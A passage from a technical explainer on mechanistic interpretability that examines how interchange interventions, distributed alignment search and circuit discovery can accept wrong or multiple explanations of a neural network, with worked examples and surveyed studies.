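- the exact score, with separate results for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that should not;
- the scores of a random subspace and of the whole vector at the same place;
- what the researchers did to the parts that the explanation leaves out;
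- the number of tests and the margin of error, and whether anyone watched the results before deciding to stop;
- how many places, sizes and hypotheses the researchers tried, and whether they tested the final choice on fresh inputs;
- how much the explanation and its score change with resampled data, another random start and another reasonable ablation.

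## Can a wrong explanation pass the tests?

An explanation can predict the result of every interchange intervention and still be wrong about how the network works. The alignment map transforms the activations before a swap and reverses the transformation afterwards, and a map that is flexible enough can produce the predicted answer itself.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for which a wrong explanation passes the tests. The circuit solves the equality task with two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair is equal, and D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. The output C copies D₂, so nothing depends on D₁. Yet the circuit matches the XNOR algorithm, which compares each pair to get B₁ and B₂ and then compares those two results, if we let B₁ be D₁ and let B₂ be 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal.

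On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), D₁ and D₂ are both 0, so B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, as they should be. If we set B₁ to 1 and leave B₂ at 1, D₁ has to become 1, and so does D₂, because B₂ is 1 only when the two are equal. C then changes to 1, as the algorithm predicts, but the intervention wrote this answer into D₂, so the circuit did not compute it.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this can be done for any algorithm. If a network and an algorithm meet five assumptions, each layer has an invertible alignment map under which the algorithm correctly predicts every swap, including swaps of several variables at once. The assumptions are:

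1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. For every possible answer, each layer has some activations that make the network clearly prefer it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
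5. The network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. The small hand-built equality network does not meet it because it loses information, and that loss ruled out the rival algorithm. Larger networks may lose no information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights meets the assumption with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. In their trained equality networks, they checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

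The proof builds the map layer by layer. In an example with the network that adds three numbers, the base is (1, 2, 3), the source is (4, 6, 9), and the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers first.

1. Give every activation vector that the network can produce a new description in which each single coordinate identifies the whole vector, and therefore the input. This is possible because there are only countably many vectors to label and uncountably many real numbers to use as labels.
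2. Copy one coordinate from the source into the base. That coordinate now identifies (4, 6, 9), while the others still identify (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we are free to choose which activations it stands for.
3. Work out what the algorithm predicts for the mixture, which is 4 + 6 + 3 = 13. By the third assumption, some activations make the network answer 13. Let the mixture stand for those.
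4. Do the same for every other mixture. Close to any activations that clearly give 13 are uncountably many others that also give 13, so no two mixtures have to share the same ones and the map stays invertible.

Under the hypothesis that the network adds the last two numbers first, the prediction would be 1 + 6 + 9 = 16, and step 3 would choose activations that give 16. Both hypotheses would have an IIA of 100%, because the map acts as a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The fifth assumption is needed for runs without a swap, where the map cannot change the output.

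### What flexible maps do in practice

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but training might never find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: groups of ordinary neurons, the rotations that DAS uses, and reversible neural networks, which can transform activations nonlinearly but can still be inverted exactly. They scored all three on swaps that were not in the training data.

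In networks with three layers of 16 neurons trained on the equality task, rotations did much worse in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS experiments. When reversible networks replaced the rotations, the drop disappeared and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The earlier conclusion that the two comparisons can no longer be changed separately in layer 3 is therefore true only of linear maps. In networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, the most flexible maps still reached an IIA of over 80%, against about 50% by chance.

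The second experiment used the name task and four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two, and it answers with the other name. Only the two larger models learn the task, but flexible maps reached 100% IIA in untrained versions of all four. The untrained models' wrong answers did not lower this score because IIA counts only runs with a swap. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, whereas an eight-layer map scored close to 100% from the start of training to the end. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

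A third experiment is more troubling because the researchers knew the right answer. Let p, q and r each be true if a certain pair of objects is equal. The conditions "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always agree, but the algorithms that compute them have different intermediate steps. The researchers used interchange intervention training to build one algorithm or the other into the second layer of a network, then tested both algorithms.

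| Algorithm built into the network | Rival's IIA with rotations | Rival's IIA with flexible maps |
|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | about 0.75 | almost 1 |
| q and (p or r) | about 0.65 | 1 |

The correct algorithm scored almost perfectly with either kind of map. Rotations could tell the two apart, and flexible maps could not.

### New inputs and linear maps as safeguards

The theorem does not guarantee that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. In the name task, Sutter and colleagues first used training and test sets that shared names but no sentences. They then tested the maps on names that were not in the training set. In the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even the flexible maps now failed. In the trained model, flexible maps still scored 100% and rotations scored reasonably high.

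This is a good reply to the result on untrained language models, where the maps had apparently learned something about particular names, but a weaker one to the experiment with p, q and r. The objects in that experiment were random vectors, so almost every test input was new, and the wrong algorithm still passed. New inputs can expose a map that has memorised its training data, but not one that has learned the rival algorithm as a general rule.

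The other safeguard is to allow only linear maps. In their 2023 paper on DAS, Geiger and colleagues had already tested whether rotations alone can produce a match. They ran DAS on equality networks with random weights, which got 50% of the answers right, and varied the width of the hidden layer but kept the input at 16 numbers. DAS could not raise IIA at all in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

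Geiger and colleagues concluded that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That seems right for the small networks but too strong for the wide ones. A wide layer contains many random combinations of the inputs, and a rotation has far more entries to adjust (2.56 million for 1,600 neurons, compared with 256 for 16). Language models are also wide, with vectors of thousands of numbers. Width doesn't always lead to a false match. On a randomly weighted network with Alpaca's architecture, Boundless DAS did barely better than always giving the most common answer. But in the Pythia experiments, rotations sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

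Banning non-linear maps may also rule out variables that need them. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude, so no rotation can separate the two. Geiger et al. add that nobody has yet found a causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map.

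The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that linear maps may miss variables, while unrestricted maps can find any variable. Researchers who train probes faced the same choice between simple and complex classifiers and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear variables. They could not formally justify the conclusion that Pythia encodes its variable linearly, though they found it tempting because rotations followed the model's progress so closely.

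### An older argument about rocks

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar worry about computation. They argued that on a loose enough definition, practically any object implements practically any computation. For example, a rock that warms in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we label the first and third states "A" and the second "B", the rock has run a program that goes from A to B and back to A.

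David Chalmers replied that each component of a program's state must correspond to a separate part of the system. Those parts must also affect one another according to the program's rules, including under conditions that never arise. A list of labels is not enough for the rock to pass this test, because nothing about the rock makes state B follow state A in general.

Causal abstraction has similar requirements, which interchange interventions test. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because it matches every algorithm to every suitable network while still meeting the causal requirements.

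They accept this, and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a map, however contrived, lets a researcher control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such statement is a good explanation. They argue that if we cared only about one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one network at one moment, we could hardly ask for more than this kind of control. But researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, want to know what it will do after further training, and are interested in open-ended tasks.

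Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs match when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If the XNOR algorithm explains this, and she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should succeed with arrows too. If she fails, whatever plays the part of B₂ does not represent sameness in general. Similarly, an algorithm that a network encodes natively should extend to new inputs, whereas a contrived map gives us no reason to expect this. As evidence, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating a causal variable helps predict how a language model will behave on new versions of a task.

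This turns a dispute over definitions into a prediction that researchers can check. It doesn't settle beforehand which maps to allow, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right limits to differ between kinds of system and task.

### Swaps that switch on a dormant pathway

A wrong explanation can also pass when the map is a simple rotation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an "interpretability illusion" in which swapping a subspace makes a model behave as if a feature had changed, even though the model normally computes its output in another way. The subspace combines a part that carries the feature but has no effect on the output with a dormant part that could affect the output but does not respond to the feature in ordinary runs.

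We can adapt the network that gave misleading probe results, which adds i, j and k. Unit a holds i + j but does not affect the output, and unit t holds the total. We remove the unused unit for k and add a unit d that is 0 on every input and has an output weight of 2. The output is t + 2d, which equals t in ordinary runs.

The hypothesis is that the network first computes i + j and then adds k. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, copying i + j from the source should give 9 + 3 = 12. Suppose DAS rotates the axes for a and d by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are (a + d)/√2 and (a − d)/√2. In the base, both are 3/√2. Copying the first one from the source changes it to 9/√2. Rotating the axes back gives a = (9 + 3)/2 = 6 and d = (9 − 3)/2 = 3.

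| Run | a | t | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Source | 9 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Base with only a copied | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Base with only d copied | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Base with the rotated coordinate copied | 6 | 6 | 3 | 12 |

The output is 12, as predicted, and the prediction also holds for every other pair of inputs. The swap always changes d by half the difference between the two partial sums, and the weight of 2 doubles that change. Copying everything except this coordinate gives 15 − 6 = 9, which is also what the hypothesis predicts if only k comes from the source. Both variables therefore have an IIA of 100%, although the network never uses i + j to produce its answer.

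Makelov and colleagues ask what further evidence would show that a subspace is the one the model uses, and they do not conclude that subspace swaps are useless. In their 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than from a basic flaw in the method. They also argued, according to Sutter and colleagues, that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

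The example supports the second point. The output depends on the rotated coordinate, because changing it alone changes the answer. In ordinary runs, the other rotated coordinate always cancels its effect. If a cause is anything that changes the output when we intervene on it, the coordinate is a cause. But t produces the answer when nobody intervenes, so an explanation of how the network adds numbers needs to identify t.

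A researcher can check for this problem by splitting the subspace into the part that later layers read and the part they ignore, then swapping only the part they read. In this example, that part is d, and swapping it has no effect. The split is easy here because the output is a weighted sum. It is harder in a deep network because the later layers are non-linear, and what they ignore on one input may matter on another.

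### Internal states that never occur naturally

After the swap in the example, d is 3, a value it never has in an ordinary run. A swap copies only values that the network produces on its own, but it can combine them in new ways. When DAS copies one rotated coordinate and leaves the other, even single neurons can take new values.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that interventions commonly produce activations unlike natural ones. It tests three methods: shifting activations along the average difference between two groups of inputs, intervening through sparse autoencoders, and DAS. The researchers measured how far the changed activations lay from natural ones with the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that points in one set must travel to form the other. If the natural values are 0 and 2 and the changed values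 are 1 and 5, the points travel 1 and 3, so the average distance is 2. Two samples of natural activations also differ a little, so the researchers used the distance between them as a baseline. All three methods exceeded it, even shifts along a single direction, which often change behaviour as intended.

That is a reason for caution, but divergence alone does not show that an explanation is wrong. In the example, the swap moves a from 3 to 6 and d from 0 to 3. The first change is harmless because nothing uses a, but the second produces the false result. Both changes add equally to the distance, so a large shift can be harmless and a small one in a sensitive direction can change the answer. Unnatural states can also be useful. Méloux and colleagues deliberately created them by disturbing the parts that an explanation leaves out, which exposed faults that ordinary swaps had missed.

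A more specific check is to find a real input that has the combination of values the swap should create. In the addition example, the swap should produce a partial sum of 9 and a third number of 3, as in the input (4, 5, 3). On that input, a is 9, t is 12 and d is 0. After the swap, they are 6, 6 and 3. Both runs output 12, but through different units, so the swap has not reproduced what the network does with those values.

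### Controls

Researchers should repeat the whole search on a network with random weights and the same shape, including width. The repeat should use the same data, the same kind of map, and the same choice of layers and subspace sizes. If the random network scores 80%, a score of 85% in the trained network is weak evidence for the explanation.

Test inputs should differ from the training inputs in anything the map could have memorised. In the name task, this meant using new names as well as new sentences.

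It also helps to choose the family of maps before seeing any scores, and to report results for simpler maps as well. A variable that needs only a rotation is better supported than one that appears only with an eight-layer map.

Finally, a rival hypothesis should give the same ordinary outputs and be about as easy to fit. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the rival from the original DAS study, the identity of the first object, scored near 50% even with flexible maps. This is more likely because the rival is harder to fit than because training cannot find the contrived maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard favor the second explanation, but the other hypotheses in the same study reached high scores. With only 1,000 training examples, the map for this rival fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%. An object's identity can take endlessly many values, while a comparison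 is either true or false. A rival like this can fail even when the main hypothesis is also wrong. Comparing the two versions of the condition on p, q and r is a fairer test.

The addition network with the dormant unit would probably pass all four controls. Its false match needs only a rotation and works for every number. A random network of that size would be unlikely to reproduce the match, and the rival explanation, that the network adds j and k first, would fail because no combination of units represents j + k. Researchers can catch the false match only by comparing the swapped activations with those from a real input, or by swapping only what the later layers read.

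## Can two different explanations both pass?

Two explanations of the same network can also pass the same tests. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence fits it and no other. In *Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues tested whether the usual methods produce identifiable explanations. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They tried both common strategies: finding a circuit and working out what its parts compute, or starting with an algorithm and searching for where the network might run it. Neither strategy singled out one explanation. Sun and Toneva summarise the result in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) by saying that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. The theorem on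 unrestricted alignment maps is the extreme case, in which every algorithm fits.

### Harmless plurality and real conflict

Having several explanations is a problem only if they disagree about something. Suppose a network answers "true" if a and b are both true, or if c is true. Two algorithms give this answer:

- AND-first computes U = (a and b), then outputs (U or c).
- OR-first computes V = (a or c) and W = (b or c), then outputs (V and W).

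The two descriptions agree on all eight inputs. A third could go straight from the inputs to the answer, and a fourth could follow AND-first but store "not both" instead of "both". Having these extra descriptions is harmless because they are also right if AND-first is right. The third leaves out a step, and the fourth predicts the same result as AND-first for every swap.

AND-first and OR-first conflict. Suppose one researcher thinks that a group of neurons holds U, and another thinks that it holds V. All three inputs are false in the base, and a and b are true in the source. Copying U from the source makes the answer "true", but copying V leaves it "false" because W is still false. The two hypotheses predict different answers for 20 of the 64 ordered pairs of inputs, so a researcher who tested only the other 44 would accept both.

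A layer that holds only V and W also cannot contain U. When c is true, V and W are both true whatever a and b are, so they don't determine (a and b). Li and colleagues faced the same choice between two formulas in GPT-2, and they found a site for the "and" step, which favoured one of the formulas.

### Two inputs that are always equal

A puzzle posted on the forum LessWrong describes a case where the causal test seems unable to identify the obvious explanation. A model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. X₃ copies X₁, and the output X₅ copies X₃, while X₂ has no effect on the output, so the model clearly uses X₁. We consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

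The proposed explanation is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. Suppose a researcher correctly matches Y₂ with X₃ and Y₃ with X₅, but wrongly matches Y₁ with X₂. On the input (0, 0), forcing Y₂ to 1 gives the chain the values 0, 1 and 1. Forcing X₃ to 1 in the model leaves X₂ at 0 and sets X₅ to 1, so the values match, as they do in every other case. The chain therefore counts as a valid abstraction, even though it has the wrong input as the cause. According to the post, the definition in *Causal Abstraction* by Geiger and colleagues has the same problem.

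One reader suggested specifying that the explanation holds only when X₁ equals X₂. The post's author agreed that this would keep the predictions correct, but objected that the explanation would still misdescribe the mechanism. Another reader pointed out, and the author agreed, that any valid abstraction can fail if we add a new input on which the network behaves differently, so researchers always need some assumption about inputs.

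The puzzle arises only if researchers can intervene on the middle variable but not on the inputs separately. If we copy only X₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 0), the model runs on (1, 0) and outputs 1, but the wrong chain predicts 0 because X₂ is still 0. Beckers and Halpern similarly objected to exact transformation because two models with different causal structure can look alike if too few interventions are permitted.

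With a language model, the researcher can usually write a prompt in which the two pieces of information differ. If no sensible prompt separates them, the researcher can still overwrite one of the internal values, but this may put the network into a state it never enters by itself. Whether its behaviour in that state matters depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation that names X₂ works just as well for predicting answers to ordinary inputs, but a researcher who deletes X₂ to stop the behaviour will find that it continues.

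### Many circuits in pretrained models

Researchers have since found several circuits for one task in ordinary language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that can do the name task with all other connections set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every example. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit.

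Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 normally has several mechanisms for the task, rather than one mechanism with backups, but their control makes this less certain. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although the rest of the network still contained 93% of the second circuit. Either the few connections the two circuits share are essential to the second circuit, or the second circuit works only when the connections outside it are switched off. In the latter case, the search may have combined GPT-2's parts into a working circuit that GPT-2 doesn't normally use.

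In other experiments, the differences between circuits turned out to be harmless. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". In each model, they ran the circuit search three times for each of five token groups (four ranging from rare to common, and one mixed), which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for rare tokens were larger, so comparing only the diagrams might suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens differently.

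However, connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one frequency group could also replace those from another. Even repeated searches on the same group gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search. Makou and colleagues confirmed that their tests could detect a real difference by using small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another.

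In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied individual neurons using questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To reach the right answer, Scar, a model first has to identify Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. This usually changed the answer from Scar to Simba, or made the equivalent change for other questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question.

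| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions on which two separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, since a small change in any of several places was then enough to change the answer. Yavuz noticed this after seeing some of the data. Two subsets can both be sufficient to change an answer, and they conflict only when someone calls one of them *the* mechanism.

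*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) comes closest to finding a real conflict. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about GPT-2 and the name task. He varied seven choices, such as the type of ablation and the score, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour takes place and how many components it involves. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour involves many components, mostly in early layers, and the next (28%) was that it involves a few, mostly in late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time.

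This figure overstates the disagreement, because much of it is only about circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the dominant layers differed 27% of the time. "Mostly early" and "mostly late" also don't necessarily contradict each other, since the circuit Wang and colleagues traced by hand has important heads in both early and late layers.

The circuits also behaved differently, which is stronger evidence. Mahale measured whether they got the same sentences right using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found a score of 0.015. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. So many of these explanations would not pass an ordinary test of faithfulness. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, and their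 errors still rarely coincided.

Mahale varied the method, whereas Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the inputs. This may be why Mahale found conflict and they did not, but the tasks and models also differed.

### Stating the assumptions

If the evidence alone doesn't single out an explanation, the researcher must add assumptions that do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state these assumptions, as economists do when they make causal claims. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the swap doesn't activate a dormant pathway. For DAS, one is that the search finds a real alignment instead of creating one. A high IIA alone can't show that this assumption holds.

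Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, including the studies of the GPT-2 name circuit and of Alpaca's price comparison. None had a section that stated its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight relied at least partly on a good score where they needed such a statement. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. A further check of 30 papers also found no such section, but this adds little evidence, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue.

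Lin and Liu propose that a paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list the assumptions. It should also test at least one assumption or say what would count against each, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. In the equal-inputs puzzle, the researcher would have to write that changing X₂ alone would change the output, so anyone could see what to test. Lin and Liu concede that these statements could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for real tests.

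### Recognising the same explanation

Another response is to work out when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva try to decide whether two networks share an interpretation without saying what it is. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear map can turn one set into the other. If the two networks work in the same way, each network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. The score is near 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

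One test of the method used networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Six hand-written algorithms do this, four by sorting and two by looking for duplicates, and each had 100 implementations. Pairs of implementations of the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a duplicate-finding one averaged only 0.01. On the name task, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had also found that the families use different circuits.

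The method could save work, because an explanation of a small model might also hold for a larger one. But it relies on changing only irrelevant components, and identifying those depends on a circuit that may not be unique. Sun and Toneva also stress that whether networks share an interpretation depends on its level of detail. All networks that give the same answers share an interpretation that specifies only inputs and outputs, while no two different networks share one that specifies every weight.

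Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, study when blocks keep the same meaning if two researchers describe the activations with different coordinates. They assume that each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates, as in DAS. They prove that every constructive abstraction built on the blocks remains valid if the new description only changes coordinates reversibly within each block and then reorders the blocks. Any other reversible change invalidates at least one such abstraction.

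For example, let x₁ and x₂ be 0 or 1, each in its own block. A new description keeps y₂ = x₂ but sets y₁ to 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and to 0 otherwise. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means setting y₁ equal to y₂, so this intervention no longer fixes one block at a chosen value.

Two researchers who find the same subspace but choose different axes inside it therefore don't disagree. The proof assumes the blocks and the abstraction are already correct, so it can't help anyone find them. In a small experiment on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred edits from one autoencoder to four others with little error. They excluded six more because these didn't reconstruct the data well enough.

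### How much should an explanation have to settle?

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help its user predict and control what matters to them. Chen and colleagues suggest treating each circuit as one of many valid ways for the model to do the task. A developer who wants to change the model's answer can use whichever circuit works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so how well a proposed explanation fits the network is a well-defined question. Two explanations can still both be acceptable under this view if one is a short description of a mechanism and the other is a detailed description of the same mechanism. But the view leaves less room for accepting both an AND-first and an OR-first account of the same neurons.

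Regulation is a practical reason to require more of an explanation than passing a test. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale argues that an explanation is worth filing only if a second analyst would file a compatible one, and proposes measuring how many defensible analyses agree. Analysts could all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove an explanation correct. If they disagree, that is a good reason to run a test that can distinguish between their explanations.

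A developer may need the same test to change a network, for example to stop c from triggering the answer "true". If the network runs AND-first, cutting the connection from c to the output is enough. If it runs OR-first, the developer also has to cut c's connections to both V and W, because c can still change the answer if either one remains.
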